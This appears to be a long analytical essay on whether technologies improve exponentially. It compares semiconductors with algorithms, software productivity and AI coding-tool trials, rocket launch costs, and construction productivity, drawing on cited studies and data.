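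Steady growth is exponential even at rates as low as these, and over a century it adds up. Indoor lamps, at 2.6% a year, became about 30 times as efficient over 133 years. *What's so funny 'bout peace, love, and exponential economic growth?*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, quotes a later Smil essay for The Wall Street Journal, according to which the energy that the best batteries store per kilogram rose twelvefold between 1900 and 2022, or 2% a year. The newsletter mistakenly calls this "So very much not exponential." Of Smil's examples, only the speed of travel really departs from exponential growth. It rose 25-fold as aeroplanes replaced ocean liners and then stopped rising.

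Smil's examples also improved relatively slowly. Of the 53 improving technologies in Farmer and Lafond's table, 43 became cheaper by more than 3% a year, including cars and solar modules, though chemicals make up a large share of that count. Smil mostly measured physical quantities such as yield per acre or light per watt, which miss any savings from producing the same thing more cheaply.

The measured rate also depends on the period. In Magee's data, the energy stored per kilogram of battery grew at a log rate of 0.07 between 1970 and 2004. That is about elevenfold in 34 years, almost as much as Smil found over 122 years. The two series are not strictly comparable, because Magee's group counted record-breakers and Smil counted batteries in wide commercial use, but the long-run average of 2% seems to include a much faster stretch. The choice of years can matter a lot even for a fast-improving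 technology. For DNA sequencing, Magee's group estimated a rate of 0.29 from seven observations between 1970 and 2004, about a third of Farmer and Lafond's 0.84.

For lighting, Smil followed the best lamps of any kind across several generations of technology and found that they improved by about 3% a year. Magee's group followed only LEDs, measured by the light each lamp gave out, and found 36% a year between 1972 and 2009. Early LEDs were so dim that they could improve as fast as chips for decades before they mattered for lighting a room. A new technology can therefore improve extremely fast while the service it provides improves slowly, and Smil's figure is more useful to people who care about the service.

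### Are semiconductors the exception?

Chips are near the top of every comparison, but they improved more slowly than six of Magee's 28 domains (one of which was memory chips) and 11% of Singh's 1,757. Not all of the faster fields were brief spurts, since wireless communication improved at 0.50 a year between 1970 and 2009. Some of the fast fields probably owe part of their speed to chips. Wireless equipment and medical scanners, for example, depend on cheap computation to process their signals. That would make them weaker evidence that something unrelated to chips can improve as fast. Hard disks and DNA sequencing are better evidence, since neither works by shrinking transistors, though sequencing laboratories also need computers. Exponential improvement is common, but improvement as fast as that of chips seems rare, and keeping it up so steadily for nearly four decades seems rarer still.

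How rare rapid improvement appears depends on which technologies are in the data. Nagy and colleagues and Farmer and Lafond both used whatever data were available rather than a random sample. A product was included only if someone had thought it worth tracking for ten years or more. This favours products that survived, as Nordhaus cautioned, and products whose prices were visibly changing, so the sample probably overstates how fast technologies in general improve.

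Farmer and Lafond then set aside the 13 technologies that failed their test, including crude oil, petrol, cane sugar and nuclear electricity, because they wanted to forecast improvement. Some of these may well have been improving, since the test can miss a slow trend when prices are noisy. American corn got cheaper at about 0.02 a year, but its price swung so much (a standard deviation of 0.17) that 34 years of data were not enough to establish a trend, although field trials show that yields were rising. Putting all 13 back lowers the median only from about 0.07 to 0.06. The exclusion matters more if "53 technologies improved exponentially" is read as a finding about technology in general, because technologies were counted only if they passed the test for improvement.

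Changes in quality, by contrast, make the data understate improvement. The price of a black-and-white television fell at a rate of 0.07 a year, but the sets also got better, so buyers gained more than the price shows. Coal and nuclear plants became cleaner and safer, but the data count the expense of these improvements only as a higher cost of electricity. Farmer and Lafond would have liked to correct for this but judged that it would take too much work, and dropping every doubtful case would have left them little data.

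Their table has no entry for software, rockets, civil engineering or steel, the four fields that sceptics contrast with chips. The closest entry is the cost of building onshore gas pipelines, which fell at a rate of 0.02 a year over 14 years, but so erratically that it is among the 13 that failed the test. Such gaps are likely because the method needs cost records for a unit that stays the same for decades, such as a kilogram of polyester or a kilowatt-hour, and each program or bridge is usually a different product.

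## Has software development improved exponentially?

Software can improve in three ways. Programmers can write it faster, its algorithms (the step-by-step methods that programs follow) can need less computation, and the finished products can get better. These have improved at very different rates. Rough estimates suggest that programmers' productivity rose by 5% to 10% a year between the 1950s and the 1980s. Some algorithms have improved faster than chips, while about half have hardly improved. Long records of the quality of finished products exist in only a few fields, such as chess. Since 2025, AI tools that write code have probably sped up programmers again, but researchers disagree about how much.

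### Why Brooks expected no breakthrough

*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986), the best-known argument that software can't keep up with hardware, separates essential difficulties from accidental ones. Essential difficulties belong to the problem itself, since somebody has to work out what the software should do in every case and how all its parts fit together. Accidental difficulties, such as having to spell out a design in one particular machine's instructions or waiting hours for a result, come from the tools.

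Better tools remove only accidental difficulties, so the gain depends on how much of the work those make up. If a share a of all effort is accidental, and a perfect tool cuts it to nothing, productivity rises by a factor of

1/(1 − a)

If accidental work takes up half the effort, a tool that eliminates it doubles productivity. If it takes up 80%, the gain is fivefold, and at 90% it is tenfold. Brooks doubted that accidental work still took up nine-tenths of the effort, and predicted that no single development in the following decade would make programmers ten times as productive. He relied on his experience as a manager, since nobody had measured the share.

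Four things make the essential part hard. A large program has more different parts than almost anything else people build, and the interactions between them grow faster than the number of parts. Software has to conform to the arbitrary rules of the institutions and machines around it. Users keep asking for changes, because software is easier to change than a bridge. And a program has no shape in space, so engineers can't draw it the way architects draw a building.

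Software's complexity explains much of why it has not improved the way chips have. A chip contains millions of copies of a few components, but programmers merge similar parts of a program when they notice them, so making a program bigger mostly takes more design work. Copying the finished program costs almost nothing, so there is little manufacturing cost to cut.

Brooks thought that software's pace was normal and hardware's was the anomaly. Computers' performance per dollar had risen a millionfold in 30 years (a log rate of 0.46 per year, or a doubling every 18 months), which no other technology in history had matched. This happened because computer making had changed from an assembly industry into a process industry.

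The essay recommends buying software instead of building it, testing early prototypes, growing programs gradually and training great designers, and it predicts that steady work on these will eventually yield a tenfold gain. That gain would mean improvement of 26% a year over ten years, or 8% a year over 30. The essay argues against a sudden leap from one invention, but its prediction is compatible with exponential improvement at the rates common in other technologies.

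### How much more productive programmers became

According to Brooks, most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. These languages let programmers write operations and formulas instead of machine instructions. If the gain came only from removing accidental work, that work had taken up at least 80% of programmers' effort. Time-sharing, which let many programmers use one computer at once and get quick answers, brought a smaller gain, and its benefit was limited because people don't notice delays below about a tenth of a second. Sets of tools designed to work together, such as those of the Unix operating system, also raised productivity, by an unmeasured amount.

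High-level languages date from the 1950s, so a fivefold gain from them over the 30 years before the essay is about 5.5% a year. If time-sharing and the new toolsets had each doubled productivity as well, the total gain would be twentyfold, or about 10% a year. Farmer and Lafond's median for falling costs, a log rate of 0.07, lies between the two. Both productivity figures are guesswork, because nobody kept a long record of programmers' output in a consistent unit.

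Lines of code are the easiest thing to count, but counting them can reward bad work. A programmer who solves a problem in 50 lines has usually done better than one who needs 500, but gets a tenth of the credit. High-level languages brought the largest known gain in productivity, but a count of lines could miss nearly all of it because these languages need fewer lines for the same job. Function points avoid this by counting what a program offers its users, such as screens, reports and files, and weighting each item by its difficulty. But people have to judge the weights, and the count misses work that users never see, such as making a program faster or more secure. Like lines of code, function points also don't measure whether anybody needed the program.

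### Algorithms improve in leaps, or not at all

Algorithms are easier to measure than programmers, because the number of steps an algorithm needs can be worked out mathematically. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) covers 113 families of algorithms, drawn from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Each family solves one problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route. An algorithm counted as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem than that of earlier algorithms.

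The size of the problem matters enormously. Sorting n items by a simple method takes about n² steps, and a good method takes about n × log₂ n. For a thousand items the good method is about 100 times as fast, and for a million it is about 50,000 times as fast. Sherry and Thompson therefore calculated improvement for three sizes, and compared it with the average gain in processor performance between 1978 and 2017:

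| Size of problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 18% | 6% |
| A million | 30% | 15% |
| A billion | 43% | 28% |

Families varied widely around the median. Just under half showed little or no improvement even on large problems, in some cases because they had already reached the mathematical minimum. For example, no method that sorts by comparing items can do better than roughly n × log₂ n steps, so that family cannot improve further. Another 14% of families improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because somebody replaced a method whose steps grew exponentially with one whose steps grew far more slowly. These gains are real but hard to compare with those of chips, since nobody would have run the old method on a million items.

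Even the yearly rates are misleading, because progress came in rare jumps. For example, one family of algorithms builds search trees, which are structures for looking things up quickly. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth found one that takes about n³ steps, and in the same year Hu and Tucker found one that takes about n × log n, which was still the best exact method fifty years later. A single 50,000-fold jump averages 24% a year over 50 years, even if nothing improved in the other 49, so it would be a mistake to extend that rate into the future. The jumps have also become rarer, as researchers improved 34% of the known families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades.

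Practical programs have progressed more smoothly than this theory suggests. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, examined logic puzzles (satisfiability problems), game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems and machine learning. In many of these, better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware did, and they improved in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve.

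Integer programming improved fastest. It finds the best plan when the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline should put on each route. No known method solves every such problem quickly, so a worst-case measure would show little progress. But some commercial programs doubled in speed every year on the same hardware, a log rate of 0.69, which is faster than chips improved over any long period. The evidence includes tests of successive versions of the program CPLEX on 1,852 problems.

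Grace warned that people noticed integer programming because it had improved so much. The tests also ran old versions on modern problems, which probably favours the newer versions. Competitions are better evidence because their organisers can't know in advance who will do well. In satisfiability competitions, the programs got only 5% to 15% faster each year. Algorithms for training AI, like integer programming, have improved quickly.

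### What reached the users

Chess programs have one of the longest performance records in software. In Grace's data, their Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, rose by about 50 points a year for four decades. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a linear gain of 50 points a year is an exponential gain in the odds against a fixed opponent, which multiply by about 1.33 each year. About half the gain came from faster computers. Go programs improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year for three decades, and hardware again accounted for about half.

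By contrast, speech recognition, translation and similar programs showed steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy up to 2013. But going from 90% to 91% accuracy may add more to a translation program's usefulness than going from 30% to 31%. Grace pointed out that progress that slows on one scale always accelerates on some other, so the scale has to be based on what users care about.

Nobody has such a scale for most software. Users did not get all of hardware's progress as speed, because high-level languages and operating systems use extra memory and machine time to save programmers effort. Brooks thought this an excellent use of cheap hardware, but it means that some of software's past productivity gains came from Moore's law.

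### Trials of AI coding tools

Brooks argued in 1986 that AI would not bring the tenfold gain, because the hard part of software is "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it". AI then meant speech recognition and "expert systems", which applied rules that programmers had collected from human experts. Current tools take a request in English, write the code, run it and correct the errors, so they can do far more of the work.

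The most careful early test found that AI tools slowed developers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

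The trial's strength is that the developers defined each task before the coin flip. Earlier field studies found gains of 14% to 51%, but they counted lines of code, saved changes or proposed changes, all of which can go up without more work getting done. The trial's weakness is that the setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. The developers knew these projects very well, but only 44% of them had used Cursor before.

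METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with better tools, 57 developers (10 of them from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown for the returning developers and from a 15% saving to a 9% slowdown for the new ones.

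These figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did held back some tasks because they might be assigned to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that took two hours with AI and 20 hours without, which would have shown a tenfold gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

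The missing tasks mean the effect could be much larger, but it isn't clear by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reweighted the data towards the developers and tasks that gain most from AI, using assumptions chosen to favour a high estimate, and estimated a speedup of about 20%. But reweighting can't recover the results of tasks that nobody submitted.

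Larger studies from 2026 focus more on how people use the tools than on what they gain. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the agent, which is strong evidence that they find it useful but doesn't give a rate of improvement. People in a METR survey estimated that AI made them about twice as productive. The developers in the 2025 trial overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, and if the survey respondents made the same error, AI made them only about 1.3 times as productive. People have more experience with the tools now, so the error may have shrunk.

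### Forty-five times as much code

The most dramatic figures come from Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* reports that the number of lines of code each engineer added per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reported figures from Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

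The prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. If the two documents count the same thing, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. It had risen only about 40% the quarter before. Either the definitions differ, or teams of agents began to produce far more code.

Brooks's condition for a tenfold gain was nine-tenths of the effort, so a 90% share of lines does not meet it by itself. Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25% to 35% of the work of making and maintaining software. Even if that part took no time and the rest stayed the same, productivity would rise by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.5. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which examined an earlier, similar claim by Amodei, also argued that the share suggests a larger gain than engineers get and depends heavily on what one counts.

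How much more valuable work does the extra code represent? Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work this out from the eightfold figure, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the result. The calculation treats a researcher's output Y as a combination of code, C, and everything else, E:

Y = C^β × E^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time people spent on coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If the amount of code grows by a factor of 8 and nothing else changes, output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

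The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work, such as planning experiments. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in this formula. At 0, extra code is useless without a matching amount of everything else. Brooks's argument assumes an elasticity of 0, so infinitely fast coding would only double the output of someone who used to spend half their time on it. Kwa rejects this assumption because people in that position would never write more than twice as much code, and people at Anthropic wrote eight times as much.

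For an eightfold increase, the elasticity turns out to matter very little. For the 45-fold increase in the prospectus, the same equations give a much wider range:

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain in output if code rises 8-fold | Gain in output if code rises 45-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code replaces other work poorly) | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| 2 (code replaces other work easily) | 2.9 | 12 |

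So as the volume of code grows, it becomes a worse measure of productivity. The calculation also assumes that people only produce code worth their time, and that a new line is worth as much as an old one. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa says METR staff now have AI build things they would never have written by hand, such as a program that diagrams all the tasks in a project. Allowing for such effects, Kwa's central estimate is that the eightfold figure corresponds to a productivity gain of about 2.5 times.

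Direct evidence on value suggests a gain of similar size. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its best model than they would without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the truth was somewhat lower, and correcting for the 1.5-fold overestimate in the 2025 trial would give 2.7. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But nobody had thought the fixes worth that much of a person's time, so their value to the company was lower. Code that passes its tests may also be unusable, since METR found that project maintainers would reject many AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench, a standard test of bug fixing.

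A 2.5-fold gain since 2024 would be well short of tenfold, but over about two years it is a log rate of 0.46 a year, the pace Brooks attributed to hardware. It follows four years in which code per engineer didn't grow, so it looks more like a jump than an established trend. It could also be the start of a larger gain, because Brooks's 1986 argument assumes that tools don't do the essential work, and these tools have begun to do some of it. According to Anthropic, engineers can now give Claude a vaguely specified problem and let it find the method. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. People are still better at choosing which problems to work on. They also have to check the results, and the company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

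## Have rockets improved exponentially?

The average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit, adjusted for inflation, fell about 22-fold between 1960 and 2025. That is 4.7% a year, about a tenth of the log rate at which transistors got cheaper. The fall came in two bursts, with about twenty years of stagnation between them. The top speed of crewed vehicles rose quickly until 1969 and then stopped rising.

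### Why a rocket is mostly propellant

A rocket gains speed by throwing mass backwards, and at launch it has to carry all the mass that it will later throw. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the resulting formula in 1903:

Δv = u × ln(m₀/m₁)

Δv is the speed the rocket gains, u is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass before the engines fire, and m₁ is the mass left when the propellant (fuel and oxygen) has run out. Solving for the mass ratio gives m₀/m₁ = e^(Δv/u).

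A satellite in low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, moves at about 7.8 km/s. Overcoming gravity and air resistance takes roughly another 1.6 km/s, so the rocket needs about 9.4 km/s in total. Engines that burn kerosene with liquid oxygen have an exhaust speed of about 3.3 km/s. The ratio of launch mass to mass after the burn is therefore e^(9.4/3.3), or about 17, so propellant makes up 94% of the launch mass. The other 6% has to include the tanks, engines and payload, but the tanks and engines alone weigh about that much.

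Engineers get around this by dropping empty tanks during the flight. If two stages each supply 4.7 km/s, the mass ratio for each is about 4.2, so 24% of a stage's starting mass remains when it burns out. If the empty stage makes up 6% of the starting mass, 18% is left after it is dropped. After two stages, the payload is 0.18 × 0.18, or about 3% of the launch mass.

Real rockets do slightly better. SpaceX's main rocket, Falcon 9, weighs about 550 tonnes at launch and can carry about 23 tonnes to low orbit, according to the company's share prospectus, *S-1/A* (2026). Its payload is 4% of its launch weight. Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon between 1968 and 1972, weighed about 2,800 tonnes and could carry about 118, which is also 4%.

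Better engines can't raise this share much, because chemistry limits the speed of the exhaust. Hydrogen and oxygen, the best propellants in regular use, release about 13.4 million joules per kilogram. If all of that energy became motion, the exhaust would leave at √(2 × 13.4 million), or about 5,200 metres per second. The Space Shuttle's main engines, which NASA first flew in 1981, already reached about 4,400. A perfect engine's exhaust would be only about 17% faster, whereas chip makers in 1975 could still shrink transistors for decades.

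Launch costs have much more room to fall. Falcon 9 burns a little over 20 kilograms of propellant per kilogram of payload, but most of it is cheap liquid oxygen, so propellant accounts for something like $10 of the price of nearly $3,000 per kilogram. Nearly all the rest pays for hardware and people.

### What a kilogram has cost

*From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) covers 4,405 launches from 1960 to 2025 by more than 330 kinds of rocket. It converts every cost to 2024 dollars and every payload to its equivalent in low Earth orbit. The costs include making and preparing each rocket, but not research and development.

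The average was $87,023 per kilogram in 1960 and fell to roughly $20,000 by the early 1970s, while the United States and the Soviet Union raced to the Moon. It rose slightly after Saturn V retired and stayed broadly flat until the early 1990s. Then it fell again, to $3,868 in 2025. If the turning points are put at 1972 and 1992, the rates are:

| Period | Cost per kilogram (2024 dollars) | Log rate | Change per year |
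|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–2025 | 87,023 → 3,868 | −0.048 | −4.7% |
| 1960–1972 | 87,023 → about 20,000 | −0.12 | −12% |
| 1972–1992 | about 20,000 throughout | 0 | 0 |
| 1992–2025 | about 20,000 → 3,868 | −0.050 | −4.9% |
| 1972–2025 | about 20,000 → 3,868 | −0.031 | −3.1% |

Extending the trend in 1972 would have predicted a cost of about $1,700 by 1992, but costs were still higher than that in 2025. Extending the 1972–1992 trend would have predicted $20,000 for 2025, five times the actual cost. Even the long-run rate is uncertain. The 4.7% annual fall depends only on the first and last years, while Terzi and Nicoli fitted a line to all 65 years and got a fall of 2.9% a year.

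Comparisons of single rockets depend even more on which rockets are chosen. *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (Jones, 2018) compares the Space Shuttle, at $54,500 per kilogram, with Falcon 9, at $2,720, and finds a twentyfold reduction. That is a fall of about 8% a year from the Shuttle's first flight to the date of that Falcon 9 price. But the Shuttle is a very expensive starting point. A Saturn V launch cost about $185 million at the time, very roughly $1.5 billion in 2024 dollars, or $13,000 per kilogram. Measured from Saturn V's first flight in 1967, the cost fell by less than 3% a year.

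### Prices, costs and targets

Jones's two figures also measure different things. The Shuttle figure is what a launch cost NASA, while the Falcon 9 figure is SpaceX's advertised price, $62 million, divided by the rocket's maximum payload. Falcon 9 can lift that much only if it saves no propellant for landing its first stage, the booster. When the booster lands, the payload is about 17.5 tonnes and the price is about $3,500 per kilogram.

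SpaceX's own costs are probably much lower than its prices. *SpaceX files for the largest IPO*, from the investment newsletter longyield, put the list price of a Falcon 9 flight at about $74 million and the cost of an additional flight with a well-used booster at under $28 million. Neither number comes from audited accounts. If they are about right, SpaceX has kept most of the savings from reusing boosters, since its list price has risen only a little less than inflation since 2018. Most flights have no price because they carry satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's own internet service, as 123 of the 165 flights in 2025 did.

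Falcon Heavy, which straps three Falcon boosters together, shows how much the result depends on the price used. City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions* reports that the prospectus puts Falcon Heavy 92% below a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram, which is close to Terzi and Nicoli's plateau. That is about $1,500 per kilogram, or $95 million for a full load of 64 tonnes. The newsletter gives list prices that reach more than $150 million, or over $2,300 per kilogram for the same load.

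SpaceX wants to reuse both stages of Starship, its newest and largest rocket. The first 13 flights deliberately stopped short of orbit, and the 14th reached it on 28 September 2026 (Foust, 2026, *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*). On the 15th, in November, SpaceX tried for the first time to catch both stages with the mechanical arms of its launch tower. The booster failed to return to the tower and came down in the Gulf of Mexico (Xinhua, 2026, *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test*). The upper stage released 26 satellites and spent 22 hours in space before the tower caught it, the first catch of a Starship upper stage (Miller, 2026, *SpaceX makes history as Starship spacecraft caught by launch tower*). SpaceX has not yet recovered both stages from one flight.

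Starship's target launch cost is $10 to $100 per kilogram. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship*, this target assumes that a vehicle that costs about $90 million to build will fly 100 times. If it carries 100 tonnes on each flight, construction adds $9 per kilogram, compared with $90 if it flies ten times and $900 if it flies once. Spreading the $15 billion development cost over 1,000 full flights would add another $150 per kilogram, which is above the top of the target range.

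Outside estimates for the first years are around $1,000 per kilogram, but they make different assumptions about reuse. Terzi and Nicoli cite that figure for a fully reusable Starship at the start of service, and expect less than $500 within a few years. The satellite analyst Tim Farrar, quoted in *Starship's path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX's S-1* (2026), says a launch could cost as much as $100 million, or $1,000 per kilogram, if SpaceX does not achieve full reuse. In that case, Farrar wrote, Starship may not be much cheaper than Falcon 9.

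### Why launches got cheaper after 2010

Terzi and Nicoli's statistical test dates the latest acceleration to 2010, the year Falcon 9 first flew. NASA had supported the rocket's development through a programme that paid private companies to carry cargo to the space station. Reuse can't explain the start of the fall, because SpaceX didn't land a Falcon 9 booster until 2015 or fly one again until 2017. The early savings must have come from building a cheaper rocket. SpaceX makes its own engines, and in its prospectus it credits "extreme vertical integration", which means making parts that its rivals buy from suppliers. No outside study has separated the effect of vertical integration from the effects of a simpler design or competition for government contracts.

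Reuse then cut costs substantially, but most of the saving came quickly. Suppose a booster costs $30 million to build. The construction cost per flight is $30 million if it flies once, $3 million if it flies ten times, and $0.9 million if it flies 34 times, the record that the newsletter reports. Nine-tenths of the possible saving comes in the first ten flights. Refurbishing a booster reportedly costs only about $250,000, but every Falcon 9 flight still uses up a new upper stage. A flight can't cost less than making that stage, so the next large saving depends on Starship.

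The Shuttle shows that reuse doesn't make launches cheap without frequent flights. NASA reused the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew, yet the Shuttle cost several times as much per kilogram as the single-use Saturn V. The Shuttle flew fewer than five times a year on average. Launch pads, factories and engineers cost nearly the same whether a rocket flies five times a year or 165. SpaceX launches far more often than NASA did with the Shuttle, so it spreads these costs over more flights. Its own Starlink satellites account for most of the demand, so it doesn't have to wait for other customers to want more launches.

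### How much practice rocket makers have had

Rocket launch costs fit Wright's law. Terzi and Nicoli found that they fell 21.2% with each doubling of cumulative payload. The rate was 17% during the Cold War and about 44% afterwards.

The cost has fallen about fivefold since the early 1990s, which takes fewer than three doublings at a 44% reduction per doubling. Much of that fall came from the arrival of Falcon 9, so the rate is weak evidence of how much the next doubling will reduce the cost.

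Practice in building a single family of rockets lowered cost much less, by about 6% per doubling, or 8% since the Cold War. Before 1995, individual families became more expensive, and the average cost fell only because launches moved to cheaper rockets. Since then, individual families have also become cheaper, but the move to cheaper rockets has lowered the average more. Lower launch costs therefore depend on somebody introducing a much better rocket, which happens rarely.

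The 4,405 launches in the dataset amount to about 12 doublings, counting from the first. Gaetani and Whalley put the number of launches worldwide in 2024 at 259, then a record, and at that pace the next doubling would take 17 years. Cumulative transistor production doubled every 14 months, or more than 30 times in under four decades. University of Cambridge's *Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040* says the cost of reaching space is falling faster than that of solar panels, which is true per doubling but not per year, because launches double so slowly. Solar modules got cheaper about three times as fast per year between 1975 and 2023, falling 99.8% in total against 85.3% for launches.

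Progress in launch may now be speeding up. The payload sent into orbit grew by 4% a year from 2000 to 2019 and has grown by 31% a year since 2020. Terzi and Nicoli's central forecast is that the cost will fall to about $1,570 by 2030 and $273 by 2040, assuming growth of 13% a year and a learning rate based on the years since 2010. That is a fall of 16% a year, more than three times the average since 1960. They also tested the method on data up to 2015, and the cost after 2015 fell faster than the method predicted. They therefore consider the forecast cautious, but a method that underestimated the effect of Falcon 9 could just as easily overestimate that of Starship. Customers may also not get the full saving, because SpaceX already carries at least three-quarters of all payload.

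### The curve that pointed to the Moon

The best-known successful extrapolation in spaceflight was of speed. Kevin Kelly writes in The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, citing Damien Broderick's book *The Spike*, that in 1953 the US Air Force's research office plotted the speed of the fastest flying machines since the Wright brothers. The curve implied that a vehicle could reach orbital speed within four years, and the Moon soon afterwards. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, and Americans landed on the Moon in 1969.

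The aircraft speeds that Kelly lists do not support this. They rise from 60 km/h in 1905 to 1,215 km/h in 1953, doubling every 11 years. A straight line through them on a logarithmic chart reaches orbital speed, about 28,000 km/h, in roughly 2003. The forecast works only if the chart included missiles. Germany's V-2 rocket reached about 5,700 km/h in 1944, and a line from 1905 through the V-2 doubles every six years and reaches orbital speed around 1958. The forecast is also less mysterious because, although Kelly writes that none of the technology existed in 1953, engineers had by then been flying large rockets for a decade.

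The same line was less accurate about the Moon. It reaches the speed needed for the trip in about 1961, eight years too early, and is at more than 100,000 km/h in 1969. The crew of Apollo 10 reached 39,897 km/h that year, and nobody went faster in the next half-century. By 2026 the line would reach about 80 million km/h, or 8% of the speed of light.

Tsiolkovsky's formula explains why exponential growth in speed could not continue. Doubling the speed a rocket gains requires squaring its mass ratio, for example from 17 to about 300, so sustaining exponential growth would need mass ratios to grow far faster than exponentially. Unmanned probes have gone faster by using gravity. NASA's Parker Solar Probe passed 690,000 km/h in 2024 by falling towards the Sun, but this doesn't help spacecraft reach other destinations. Demand for faster crewed spaceflight also ran out, as it had for the airspeed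 record, because nobody had a reason to send astronauts anywhere that required more speed than the Moon.

### Will space technology become exponential later?

Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021), in *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, expect space technology to improve exponentially once space exploration becomes a commercial industry. They measured progress by how long spacecraft last, which they chose because it was simple and showed a useful trend. For craft sent to other bodies such as the Moon and Mars, lifespan doubled about every seven years, growing 10% a year. Most of the gain came before the 1990s. For NASA's missions since then, lifespan doubled every 17 years, growing 4% a year. They argue that tourism, mining and similar businesses would increase production, which under Wright's law would lead to better technology.

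Part of the early trend that Berleant and colleagues found comes from their method. They plotted each spacecraft by the year it stopped working, because the final lifespans of those still working are unknown. But a spacecraft that stopped in 1962 could not have lasted more than about five years, because the first was launched in 1957. The longest possible lifespan therefore rises with the date even if engineering does not improve. This effect is strongest in the early decades, where they found the fastest growth.

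Spacecraft have since gone into commercial production, mostly for Earth orbit, but this has not made satellites last longer. Starlink satellites last about five years, while the large communications satellites that preceded them usually lasted 15. When launches are cheap, it makes sense to build simpler satellites and replace them with better ones more often. Launch cost and payload have improved quickly since the industry became commercial, so Berleant and colleagues may yet be right about space technology in general, even if their own measure, spacecraft lifespan, declines.

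## Has civil engineering improved exponentially?

American construction has got worse since about 1970. The average construction worker produced about 40% less in 2020 than in 1970, while output per worker in the whole economy doubled. Construction productivity also lagged behind the wider economy in most other rich countries. New American highways and nuclear plants became several times as expensive. Builders kept setting records for height and span, but the records rose by only 1% to 1.5% a year on average.

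### Fifty years of falling productivity

*The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022) measures productivity as value added per full-time worker. Value added is what builders earn minus what they spend on materials and other purchases, corrected for inflation. By this measure, construction improved faster than the rest of the economy in the 1950s and well into the 1960s. From 1970 to 2020, its productivity fell by about 1% a year and ended below its 1950 level. Manufacturing productivity rose more than ninefold from 1950 to 2020, or 3.2% a year. Construction firms' capital grew slightly faster than that of the economy as a whole, so a shortage of equipment doesn't explain the difference.

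Other countries did a little better. Goolsbee and Syverson looked at 29 countries with 1996 to 2019 data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Construction productivity fell in 16 of them. Across all 29, it grew by an average of 0.4% a year, compared with 1.6% for their whole economies. At 0.4% a year, productivity takes about 170 years to double.

### Could the price data be wrong?

Buildings differ too much for statisticians to measure output by counting them, so they divide the total customers paid by a price index. If the index misses improvements in quality, the extra money paid for better buildings is treated as inflation, and productivity seems lower than it is.

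Measured productivity growth in construction depends heavily on the price index used to adjust for inflation. Until 1969, construction prices and general prices both rose by 2.4% a year. Since then, construction prices have risen by 5.5% a year and general prices by 3.4%. When Goolsbee and Syverson used the general index for construction, measured productivity in the sector grew almost as fast as in the whole economy.

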